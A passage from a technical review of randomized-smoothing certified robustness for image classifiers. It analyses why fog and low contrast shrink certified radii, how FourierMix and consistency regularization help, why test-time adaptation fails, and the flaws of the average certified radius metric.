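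Which frequencies do the most harm depends on the model as well as on the images. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested two vision-language models with noise of equal variance in different frequency bands. The noise did the most harm in the bands where a separate test had found the models most sensitive.

Yin and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C. They included one trained without noise but with a low-pass filter in front, which removes high frequencies from every image. The table gives accuracy on some of the corruptions, averaged over the five severities.

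| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 91.6% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 86.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
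| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

Gaussian training raised accuracy under shot noise by 25 points but lowered it by 18 points in fog and 25 under reduced contrast. Under brightness changes, it lowered accuracy no more than it did on clean images, and in snow, which Sun and colleagues also classify as low-frequency, it raised accuracy by three points. On ImageNet, Gaussian training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered it in fog from 57.2% to 47.4% and under reduced contrast from 44.5% to 35.8%.

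These networks were trained with mild noise (σ between 0 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10), but they were not smoothed, and the test images had no added noise. The weakness on fog and low contrast therefore exists in the base classifier, before any vote over noisy copies of the image.

Sun and colleagues made a certified version of the heat map, with the average certified radius (ACR) in place of the error rate. They again used a norm of 4 and 200 images for each point. For all three training methods (Gaussian noise, SmoothAdv and MACER), the ACR was high near the edges of the map but below 0.3 at middle and low frequencies. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ACR for these methods ranges from 0.461 to 0.539.

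A wave of norm 4 is 16 standard deviations of the smoothing noise in the direction of that wave, so the training noise almost never contained a single wave that strong at any frequency. The classifiers still keep a high ACR when the wave has high frequency, so they seem to be largely insensitive to fine detail, rather than just adapted to noise of the size they were trained on.

The two studies describe this pattern in compatible ways, though their wording seems contradictory. Yin and colleagues write that noise training and adversarial training "bias the model towards utilizing low frequency information", meaning the part of the image that the model uses. Sun and colleagues call certifiably robust models "biased towards high-frequency noises", meaning the disturbances that the models handle well. Both descriptions fit the same model because a model that relies on low frequencies handles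 high-frequency noise well.

### How noise hides fine detail

The power of a photograph falls roughly as 1/f² with spatial frequency f. *Stochastic Frequency Masking to Improve Super-Resolution and Denoising Networks* (2020) points out that its signal-to-noise ratio against white noise therefore falls as 1/f² too. If the image and the noise have equal power at a frequency f₀, the image has four times the power of the noise at f₀/2, but only a ninth at 3f₀. Increasing σ permits larger certified radii but also hides more of the image, because doubling σ quadruples the power of the noise and halves f₀.

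For a signal and noise of this kind, the linear filter with the smallest expected error keeps a fraction 1/(1 + (f/f₀)²) of the component at frequency f, which is 80% at half of f₀ and 10% at three times f₀. Networks trained on noisy images seem to learn similar filtering. *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (2015) reports that after fine-tuning on noisy images, the filters in a network's first layer let fewer frequencies through. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* finds that Gaussian noise encourages low-pass filtering, and suggests that the lost detail explains the lower accuracy on clean images.

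Fine detail helps an ordinary network more often than it hurts. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ImageNet network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 images. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, and only the adversarially trained network was right on another 2,140. Strong low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail, cut the ordinary network's accuracy on the 5,002 images from 100% to 23.7%. A milder filter raised its accuracy on the 2,140 images from zero to 31.8%, so fine detail had caused some of its errors there. A network that ignores fine detail avoids some errors but has less information to use when a corruption disturbs the low frequencies.

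Adversarial attacks show the same dependence. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) filtered adversarial perturbations to find which frequencies caused errors. In ordinary convolutional networks, the middle and high frequencies did, and the low ones were almost harmless. In adversarially trained networks and ordinary vision transformers, the low and middle frequencies were enough to lower accuracy. The convolutional networks used for older certificates may therefore not be a good guide to the large transformers in newer smoothed classifiers.

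The low-pass filter of Yin and colleagues is the most direct test of whether dependence on low frequencies is enough to reduce accuracy in fog. Their filtered network was trained without noise, yet it lost 8 points in fog and 13 under reduced contrast compared with the ordinary network, about half the losses from training with Gaussian noise. The comparison is rough because the filter may remove more or less detail than a noise-trained network ignores, but it shows that losing fine detail can cause a substantial part of the damage.

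### Limits of the frequency explanation

Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise can reduce accuracy in fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise that matches the average strength of the fog corruption at every frequency. The network was more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the mildest fog was 90.9%, compared with 96.1% after ordinary training. In the thickest fog it was 46.3%, compared with 74.3%.

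Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies carry so much of a natural image that a network cannot learn to ignore them as it ignores high ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure to the random perturbation, which destroys the statistics of natural images. Whichever explanation is right, two disturbances with the same average spectrum had very different effects, so a corruption's harm cannot be predicted from its spectrum alone.

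A frequency band's effect also depends on the rest of the image. Zhang and colleagues took the high frequencies of images that the ordinary network had misclassified and combined them with the low frequencies of other images. The network assigned the same wrong class to the combined image in only 0.17% of the pairs.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether relying on certain spatial frequencies makes networks robust to adversarial attacks. They first studied networks trained to match activity recorded in the human visual cortex, which are more robust than ordinary networks. Across these networks and their controls, robustness correlated with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.87), and even more strongly with reliance on frequencies from 28 to 56 cycles (0.98). Shao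 and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on each band by scrambling the phases outside it in 30% or 50% of the training images. The networks trained to rely on low frequencies became only modestly more robust, even though they relied on those frequencies much more than the brain-matched networks did. Training networks to rely on the band from 28 to 56 cycles made them less robust.

These experiments measured resistance to attacks on unsmoothed networks, so they provide little evidence about fog. However, they show that a correlation as high as 0.98 between frequency reliance and robustness can suggest the wrong cause. Heat maps require the same caution because they record where a network is sensitive but not what causes the sensitivity.

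### Contrast as a rival explanation

The rival explanation is that fog and reduced contrast shrink certificates by making the image weaker, at all frequencies alike. The calculation that follows is original analysis and not a published result. Reducing the contrast of an image x to a fraction c moves every pixel towards the mean m, so the image becomes m + c(x − m). The vote then adds noise ε with standard deviation σ:

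m + c(x − m) + ε = m + c[(x − m) + ε/c].

The expression in square brackets is the full-contrast image with noise of standard deviation σ/c. Halving the contrast at σ = 0.25 therefore has the same effect on the ratio of image to noise as raising σ to 0.5. Now suppose that the base classifier is ideal in one respect, and gives the same answer to an image at any contrast. Its p_A at contrast c and noise σ then equals its p_A at full contrast and noise σ/c. Putting this into the formula for the certified radius gives

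R(c, σ) = c · R(1, σ/c).

The factor c appears because lowering the contrast brings all images closer together. A grey truck and a grey ship are closer together than the originals were, so a smaller perturbation can turn one into the other.

The ACRs that Zhai and colleagues report for Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 allow an estimate of the effect. For σ = 0.25, the formula gives the following values:

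| Contrast | Equivalent σ at full contrast | ACR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.416 | – |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.491 = 0.246 | 41% |
| Quarter | 1.00 | 0.25 × 0.458 = 0.115 | 72% |

Zhai and colleagues trained a separate network for each σ, so the table shows roughly what Gaussian training can achieve when the network is trained for that exact contrast. A network trained only at full contrast should do worse. For comparison, Sun and colleagues' baseline lost 70% of its ACR under the contrast corruption, averaged over five severities. Much of that loss could occur even in a network with no spectral bias.

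Restoring the contrast before the vote would not avoid the loss. A fixed step that doubles the contrast of a half-contrast image also doubles any adversarial perturbation, so the radius must be halved when measured on the half-contrast image. With the same figures, the ACR would be 0.5 × 0.416 = 0.208.

The contrast factor c also applies to certificates that don't use a vote, such as CROWN-IBP's. At half contrast, a radius of 0.25 is as demanding as a radius of 0.5 at full contrast, so CROWN-IBP's similar losses do not rule out contrast as the cause.

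In effect, the vote therefore adds more noise to a low-contrast image than was used in training. Pal and Sulam studied such mismatches in theory, for two classes and full-contrast data. They found that the benefit of training noise depends on the "interference distance" between separate regions of image space that belong to the same class. Training noise can fill the gaps between regions that are close together, making the smoothed classifier more accurate, but it only shrinks regions that are far apart, which adds errors. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some training noise always helped, but the best amount did not always equal the noise in the vote, so a mismatch is not harmful in itself. Pal and Sulam studied only errors on clean inputs, so their theory does not predict how much a certificate shrinks at low contrast.

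### Weighing the two explanations

If contrast is the main cause, low-frequency corruptions that leave most of the contrast intact should do little harm. Consistent with this, brightness lowers the ACR on CIFAR-10 by only 5%, and the low-frequency group rises above the middle-frequency group on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet once fog and contrast are left out. The table extends that group comparison to CIFAR-100 and to SmoothAdv and MACER, and is calculated from Sun and colleagues' results for single corruptions.

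| Test set and training | Middle group | Low group | Low group without fog and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.393 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.427 | 0.325 | 0.410 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.436 | 0.344 | 0.434 |
| CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 0.228 | 0.155 | 0.246 |

The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-100. The two groups are level with MACER, but the low group still scores slightly lower with SmoothAdv. The ImageNet result depends on brightness, because snow and frost alone average 0.159, well below the middle group. Fog and contrast therefore account for most of the low-frequency deficit, but not always all of it.

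The heat maps are the strongest evidence that loss of contrast is not the only cause. Adding a wave to an image leaves its other components at full strength, so it does not reduce contrast. Yet the ACR falls below 0.3 when the wave has a low or middle frequency and stays high when the frequency is high. This shows that smoothed classifiers have a weakness that depends on frequency. It is less clear how much this weakness matters in fog, because each perturbation in the heat maps is a single wave, while real haze is spread over many.

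Contrast alone also makes it hard to explain the accuracies Yin and colleagues reported. Their test images had no added noise, so lowering the contrast did not change the ratio of image to noise. The network trained with Gaussian noise still scored 25 points lower than the ordinary one on these low-contrast images, so noise training must have changed the network itself. It may have made the network depend on low frequencies, as the result with the low-pass filter suggests, or trained it to treat any weak pattern as noise, whatever its frequency.

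Both causes probably contribute. Dependence on low frequencies explains the heat maps and the good results under noise, while the loss of contrast explains why fog and reduced contrast do so much more harm than changes in brightness. More varied training images may help with the first cause by teaching a network to use more of the spectrum, but they cannot undo the factor c in the certified radius.

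## How does FourierMix work, and how much does it help?

FourierMix is a data augmentation, which means it randomly alters training images so that a network learns from more variety than the training set contains. Gaussian noise mostly disturbs the weak high frequencies of a photograph, but Sun and colleagues designed FourierMix to disturb every frequency in proportion to its strength. They combine it with the Gaussian noise that smoothing needs and a form of consistency regularization, which penalizes the network during training for making different predictions on altered copies of the same image. They get their best results on CIFAR-10-C with this combination, but most of the improvement comes from consistency regularization, which also works without FourierMix.

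### AutoAugment and AugMix

AutoAugment alters training images with ordinary operations such as rotation, shifting and posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels). It uses reinforcement learning to search for the combinations that work best on a given task. Some operations change contrast, brightness, colour or sharpness, so some of the training images resemble the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C.

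AugMix, described by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) in *AUGMIX*, does without the search. It applies one to three randomly chosen operations in sequence, called a chain. It runs each photograph through three such chains, averages the results with random weights, and blends the average with the original. A long chain can distort an image beyond recognition, while averaging adds variety and keeps the result close to the photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that overlap with the standard corruptions and used no noise or blur, so the test corruptions were new to the network.

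AugMix also has its own consistency penalty, which compares the network's predictions for the original image and two altered versions. Across four network designs, the average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 29.0% with standard training to 12.5% with AugMix. AutoAugment without the overlapping operations reached 26.0%. These networks had no certificates, so it was unclear whether the gains would carry over to certified radii.

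### From photograph to training image

FourierMix keeps AugMix's chains and blending but replaces the operations. (It is not the only method to bring Fourier analysis into AugMix: Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added single-wave perturbations.) For a training image x, it works as follows:

1. Take the Fourier transform of x, which gives an amplitude A(u,v) and a phase P(u,v) for every frequency.
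2. Pick the severities s_A and s_P at random from five settings each.
3. Multiply each amplitude by its own random factor, drawn uniformly from the interval [1 − s_A, 1 + s_A].
4. Add to each phase its own random shift, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 5 radians that is cut off at −s_P and +s_P.
5. Invert the transform to get an altered image x_f.
6. Apply a random affine transformation T, such as a rotation or a shear, to the original, and blend the two as t·x_f + (1 − t)·T(x), with t random between 0 and 1.
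7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 for each of the other chains, average the chains with random weights, and blend the average with x, giving x a random share m.

The default setting in Sun and colleagues' preprint has three chains, and all the blending weights are uniformly distributed. On average, half of the final image then comes from the untouched original, a quarter from the Fourier-altered copies and a quarter from the affine ones.

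The severity settings, with phases converted to degrees, are:

| Setting | s_A | s_P on CIFAR | s_P on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 15° | 45° |
| 2 | 0.3 | 18° | 54° |
| 3 | 0.4 | 22.5° | 67.5° |
| 4 | 0.5 | 30° | 90° |
| 5 | 0.6 | 45° | 135° |

A 45° phase shift moves a wave's crests by an eighth of its wavelength. Sun and colleagues chose larger shifts for ImageNet because high-resolution images tolerate more phase noise.

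The Gaussian distribution in step 4 is nearly uniform. Its spread of five radians (about 286°) is far beyond the cut-off, so only the flat top of the bell curve remains. The probability density at the cut-off is 1% lower than at the centre for the widest CIFAR setting, and 11% lower for the widest ImageNet setting. Drawing the shifts uniformly from the same interval would produce practically the same images.

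Amplitude noise and phase noise both change a frequency component in proportion to its amplitude, A. A phase shift of θ, for example, changes it by 2A·sin(|θ|/2). At the highest CIFAR setting, the root-mean-square change is about 35% of the component's amplitude from the amplitude noise and 45% from the phase noise. At the highest ImageNet setting, the change from the phase noise alone is 118%. Blending the result with the original image then does much to keep the object recognizable.

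The amplitude of proportional noise is largest at low frequencies, where photographs are strongest. It roughly doubles when the frequency halves, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Training on both therefore exposes the network to disturbances across the whole spectrum.

But fog and reduced contrast also weaken the whole image, which the Fourier steps do not imitate. These steps multiply each frequency by a separate factor that averages 1, while a loss of contrast multiplies all frequencies except zero by the same factor below 1. Blending misaligned copies does weaken an image somewhat, but mostly in its fine detail. FourierMix should therefore prepare a model better for low-frequency disturbances than for low-contrast images.

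### Hierarchical consistency regularization

A smoothed classifier's certified radius depends on how consistently its base classifier classifies noisy copies of an image, so penalizing inconsistency directly affects the radius. Hierarchical consistency regularization (HCR) applies this penalty at two levels, across noisy copies of the same image and between the original image and its FourierMix versions.

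For each training image x₀, the method makes two FourierMix versions, x₁ and x₂. Each of the three images then receives two independent draws of Gaussian noise, which gives six predictions. Let p_ji be the class probabilities that the network assigns to image x_j with noise draw i, let p̄_j be their average over the two draws, and let p̄ be the average over all six. The penalty for disagreement between the noisy copies of x_j is

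G_j = ½ Σᵢ KL(p_ji ‖ p̄_j).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The full penalty is

L_HCR = ⅓ Σⱼ [λ KL(p̄_j ‖ p̄) + η G_j].

The term with λ penalizes differences between the original and its augmented versions. The term with η penalizes differences caused by Gaussian noise.

Suppose there are only two classes, and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.5 on the other. The average is 0.7 and G_j is about 0.10. If both copies received 0.7, the average would be the same but G_j would be zero.

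The training objective adds the usual classification loss to this penalty, because a network that always gave the same answer would have a penalty of zero. The classification loss is computed on noisy copies of the original x₀, not on the FourierMix versions, so under HCR those versions influence the network only through the penalty.

Sun and colleagues set λ = 40 and η = 10 for CIFAR-10, λ = 20 and η = 10 for CIFAR-100, and λ = η = 5 for ImageNet. When λ = η, the two levels merge, and the penalty equals λ times the average KL divergence of the six predictions from their overall mean, by a standard identity. On ImageNet, HCR is therefore an ordinary one-level consistency penalty over six copies.

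The published results also use the label "JSD", for Jensen–Shannon divergence, for two simpler penalties. The Gaussian baseline with JSD uses a method that Jeong and Shin proposed in 2020, which compares noisy copies of the same image ("noise consistency" below). AutoAugment, AugMix and FourierMix with JSD use the penalty from AugMix, which compares augmented versions of the image ("augmentation consistency" below). HCR combines both.

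### What each part contributes

Sun and colleagues tested these combinations on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. The high and low columns give the ACR on the high-frequency and low-frequency groups of CIFAR-10-C. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the clean ACR remains under low-frequency corruption.

| Training | Clean ACR | mACR | High | Low | Low / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
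| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.435 | 0.301 | 65% |
| Gaussian noise, noise consistency | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.520 | 0.346 | 65% |
| AutoAugment, augmentation consistency | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.464 | 0.343 | 79% |
| AugMix alone | 0.452 | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.324 | 72% |
| AugMix, HCR | 0.520 | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.369 | 71% |
| FourierMix alone | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.453 | 0.326 | 72% |
| FourierMix, augmentation consistency | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.504 | 0.375 | 72% |
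| FourierMix, HCR | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.521 | 0.384 | 72% |

FourierMix with HCR raises the mACR by 27% over Gaussian training, from 0.363 to 0.460. Noise consistency alone achieves nearly four fifths of that gain, raising the mACR to 0.439.

Jeong and colleagues measured about the same benefit from noise consistency, which raised mACR from 0.343 to 0.444. The gain came almost entirely from larger certified radii, since average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose by only about one point, from 64.4% to 65.6%. In fog, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.2%, although the ACR rose from 0.197 to 0.277.

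FourierMix with HCR has the same clean ACR as noise consistency, 0.535, and almost the same ACR on high-frequency corruptions. Its ACR on low-frequency corruptions is 11% higher, and the gains are larger on the hardest corruptions, at 17% for fog and 19% for reduced contrast. It is ahead on thirteen of the fifteen corruptions and slightly behind on Gaussian noise and impulse noise. A method that broadens spectral coverage should produce this pattern, which is the study's best evidence that the augmentation works as designed.

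The evidence for the Fourier operations themselves is weaker. Without a consistency penalty, FourierMix and AugMix, which has no Fourier noise, have nearly equal mACRs of 0.388 and 0.385. In fog, their ACRs are 0.220 and 0.216. With HCR, the difference grows to 5%, and FourierMix is ahead on all fifteen corruptions. Its lead is largest in the middle-frequency group, at 6.5%, compared with 4% in the low-frequency group. Sun and colleagues do not report a version with only the Fourier steps or only the affine steps, so it is unclear how much each contributes. They attribute FourierMix's lead over FACT, another Fourier augmentation, to spectral coverage.

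For the augmentation methods, Sun and colleagues added Gaussian noise to only half of the images in each training batch. This may explain why AutoAugment, AugMix and FourierMix all have a lower clean ACR than the Gaussian training baseline when used without a penalty.

On CIFAR-100 the ranking is similar. The mACR is 0.169 with Gaussian training, 0.232 with noise consistency, 0.249 with AugMix and HCR, and 0.261 with FourierMix and HCR. The low-frequency group again benefits most, with an ACR 19% higher with FourierMix and HCR than with noise consistency, compared with 10% higher for the high-frequency group.

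The benefit also depends on the size of the network. In tests by Sun and colleagues, training with FourierMix raised average certified accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, at a radius of 0.25, from 53.4% to 60.3% for a 110-layer residual network, but only from 52.4% to 55.7% for an 18-layer one. On low-frequency corruptions, the gains were 7.6 and 3.4 points, respectively. A small network may lack the capacity to learn from the extra variety, though two networks are too few to establish a trend.

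A better training objective can help as much as FourierMix without any new images. Jeong and colleagues reached an mACR of 0.475 with CAT-RS, 38% above the Gaussian baseline in the same study, while FourierMix with HCR is 27% above its own baseline. The studies used different test images and baselines, so this does not prove that CAT-RS is better. In their preprint, Sun and colleagues predicted further gains from combining their techniques with SmoothAdv or MACER, but published no results for these combinations.

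### ImageNet

On ImageNet the added value of FourierMix almost disappears from the average:

| Training | Clean ACR | mACR | High | Low | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.385 | 0.155 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Gaussian noise, noise consistency | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.581 | 0.220 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| AugMix, augmentation consistency | 0.717 | 0.391 | 0.550 | 0.238 | 0.041 | 0.064 |
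| FourierMix, augmentation consistency | 0.751 | 0.399 | 0.564 | 0.242 | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| FourierMix, HCR | 0.750 | 0.397 | 0.567 | 0.239 | 0.039 | 0.069 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that FourierMix improves on Gaussian training by 55.9%, but noise consistency alone gives a 54% improvement. The difference between FourierMix's score of 0.399 and noise consistency's 0.395 is too small to be meaningful with 350 images per corruption and severity and no repeated training runs.

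The averages are similar, but the results differ by frequency. Compared with noise consistency, FourierMix with augmentation consistency raises the low-frequency ACR by 10% and lowers the high-frequency ACR by 3%. The ACR in fog triples from 0.013 to 0.041, which AugMix also reaches, but this is still only about 5% of the clean value.

HCR does no better than augmentation consistency on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues suggest that certification is so difficult there that a strict penalty only trades accuracy for a larger certified radius. The equal weights may also contribute, since the ImageNet experiment did not test two levels with separate weights.

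### Does FourierMix remove the spectral bias?

Sun and colleagues write that FourierMix "helps eliminate the spectral bias of certifiably robust models", meaning their uneven sensitivity to spatial frequencies. On CIFAR-10, FourierMix raises the share of clean ACR retained under low-frequency corruption from 65% to 72%. AugMix with HCR reaches 71%, so nearly all of this gain does not require Fourier noise. On CIFAR-100, both methods raise the share from 55% to 64%.

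AutoAugment's much higher figure of 79% is misleading because it is a share of a small clean ACR, 0.432, the lowest among the classifiers trained with a penalty. The clean ACR is also a poor reference for what the classifier can do, since its ACR is higher under Gaussian noise (0.473) and changed brightness (0.483) than on clean images. Dividing the low-frequency ACR by the high-frequency ACR avoids this problem and gives about 74% for AutoAugment, AugMix with HCR and FourierMix with HCR.

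The same ratio can be calculated for all three image datasets. For ImageNet, the FourierMix column uses the version with augmentation consistency, which has the highest mACR.

| Low-frequency ACR as a share of high-frequency ACR | Gaussian noise | Noise consistency | FourierMix with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69% | 67% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ImageNet | 40% | 38% | 43% |

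FourierMix improves the balance in every row, but by only two to five points over Gaussian training. The absolute gap between the groups hardly changes on CIFAR-10 (0.134 with Gaussian training, 0.137 with FourierMix), and it widens on CIFAR-100, from 0.077 to 0.108, and on ImageNet, from 0.230 to 0.322. Radii grow at all frequencies, by a slightly larger percentage at low ones.

A classifier with no spectral bias might still fall short of 100%, because the corruptions in the low-frequency group could be harder. On CIFAR-10, fog and contrast account for about two thirds of the gap between the low-frequency and high-frequency groups with FourierMix and HCR. Under brightness, snow and frost, the ACR averages 0.475, which is 11% below the clean value, compared with 0.521 for the high-frequency group and 0.473 for the middle one. The ACR is 49% below the clean value in fog and 59% below it under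 reduced contrast, compared with drops of 59% and 70% for Gaussian training. The losses that remain with FourierMix and HCR are consistent with part of the damage coming from a weaker image.

The heat maps of ACR for single-wave perturbations also support the claim that FourierMix reduces the spectral bias, but not the claim that it eliminates the bias. Sun and colleagues found higher ACR at low and middle frequencies with FourierMix than with noise consistency, but in the caption they still describe the classifiers as vulnerable in that region. In their conclusion, they call the gap between high-frequency and low-frequency corruptions "still an open problem".

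### Adapting the classifier to the corruption

Augmentation prepares a network for corruptions during training, whereas test-time adaptation adjusts the trained network to the images it receives, without needing their labels. Recalculated statistics and TENT, the two methods that failed to enlarge the certificates of Sun and colleagues, are both forms of test-time adaptation. The idea is that fog shifts a network's internal signals, so the average and spread stored in training no longer match them.

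For ordinary networks, adaptation works well. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Recalculating the statistics for each batch of 200 images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 12.2 points on average, and TENT raised it by 13.3. The gains were 26 to 28 points for noise but only about 5 for weather. Adaptation lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, mostly mild changes of brightness, fog or contrast.

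This kind of adaptation would invalidate the certificate, because the theorem compares the votes of one fixed base classifier on the original image and on every nearby image. If the network recalculated its statistics from each batch, a perturbed image would change the statistics and therefore the network itself. The p_A measured on the original image would then give no guarantee about the perturbed one.

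This is why Sun and colleagues adapted the network only once per corruption, on 500 images, and froze it before certification. The certificate covers changes to the test image but not tampering with those 500 images. Both methods slightly lowered the mACR, and neither raised the ACR for any of the fifteen corruptions. The largest losses, about 0.01, were under blur.

They blame the small sample, which they say could not correct the shift and may have biased the network towards the chosen images. Guha Majumdar and Saha's results cast doubt on this. On six corruptions at two severities, recalculating the statistics from batches of only 32 images raised average accuracy from 68.5% to 82.3%, and using batches of 512 added just 1.4 points. Five hundred images should therefore be enough to estimate the statistics, at least for an ordinary network.

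A more likely reason is that a smoothed classifier has less to gain. Its base classifier was trained on Gaussian noise, and adaptation helps ordinary networks most on noise. The network also votes on corrupted images with smoothing noise added, so the statistics must fit those images. Sun and colleagues do not say whether they added this noise to the 500 images. If they did not, the new statistics were fitted to the wrong inputs.

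An experiment on clean images supports the idea that earlier noise training limits the benefit. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the statistics from a fixed set of clean images with Gaussian noise added, then certified the adapted network. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ACR from 0.702 to 1.102 for a network trained adversarially against Euclidean perturbations, which had not learned to handle the noise. It lowered the ACR of two networks that had already learned to do so, from 0.821 to 0.695 for one trained on Gaussian noise and from 0.965 to 0.908 for SmoothAdv.

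The radii should be treated with caution because Nandy and colleagues also chose a separate noise level for each test image. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) explain that earlier methods of this type were often unsound because their proofs did not cover the choice of noise level. The certificate assumes the same σ throughout the neighbourhood of an image, but the procedure might choose a different σ for a nearby image. This objection seems to apply to Nandy and colleagues' radii, but the comparison with and without adaptation still indicates how well the networks handle noise.

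Lyu and colleagues found a sound way to adapt to each image. Every step of their method sees the image only through added Gaussian noise, and the proof covers all the steps together. With noise levels σ₁ and σ₂ in two steps, the radius is the same as for ordinary smoothing with a single level σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

For an overall σ of 0.25, a first noisy image with σ₁ = 0.5 leaves σ₂ = 0.29 for the second. The first image can therefore guide the second with only a modest increase in noise, and the network can still use both for its final prediction.

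In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the first step produces a mask that hides irrelevant parts of the image. When the certificate limits the largest change to any single pixel value, hiding pixels also reduces the noise needed in the second step. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 points. They did not test common corruptions. In principle, the first step could estimate an image's haze or contrast and use that to adjust the second step, with a certificate for the whole procedure, though it would still have to work from a noisy view of an already faint image.

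## Is the average certified radius a fair measure of these results?

Most of the results so far are average certified radii (ACRs), in which every wrong answer counts as a radius of zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using the ACR. (This is Chenhao Sun, not the Jiachen Sun who led the corruption study.) They surveyed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customized the base classifier and claimed the best results to date. Seven of the ten based that claim on the ACR alone, and their certified accuracy was not better at every radius.

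### A constant classifier with a high score

The critique starts with a theorem: a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any ACR, given enough samples. Its votes are unanimous on every image. With K classes, at least one class contains 1/K or more of the test images, so a constant answer can be right at least that often. Each correct answer then gets the largest radius that n unanimous samples can certify, and therefore

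ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)),

where α is the permitted error probability. As n grows, α^(1/n) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. For the ACR to exceed a chosen value M, n must be larger than ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The published proof has this fraction upside down, but the theorem still holds.)

A constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of samples. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, it is 0.095 with 100,000 samples, and matching the 0.461 of the Gaussian-trained classifier in the corruption study would take more than 10⁷⁵. The theorem therefore has no practical effect on comparisons on clean images, but it matters for badly corrupted ones. In the thickest fog, the Gaussian-trained classifier of Jeong and colleagues had an ACR of 0.078 and was right on 31% of the images. A constant classifier would get a higher ACR while being right on only 10% of a balanced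 test set.

Chenhao Sun and colleagues also give a toy example with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the images with p_A = 1. The other is right on every image with p_A = 0.9. Their ACRs depend on the number of noisy copies per image:

| Noisy copies | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
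| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With 50 unanimous copies, the constant classifier has a lower confidence bound on p_A of 0.871, which gives a radius of 1.13 on half the images and an average of 0.565. The second classifier gets 45 votes out of 50, which gives a bound of about 0.71 and a radius of 0.544 on every image. More samples increase both radii, but the second classifier's can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. Beyond 200 samples, the constant classifier always has the higher average radius. At the usual 100,000 samples, its average is about 1.91, compared with 1.26 for the second classifier, even though the second classifier gets every image right.

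The two reversals in the table are near-ties, so the large gap at 100,000 samples is the more serious problem. Still, sample counts vary in practice. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that a hundred to a thousand times fewer samples are enough for large models, with little loss of radius. Jiachen Sun and colleagues used 100,000 for all their smoothed classifiers, so their comparisons at least don't mix sample counts.

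### Easy images count for more

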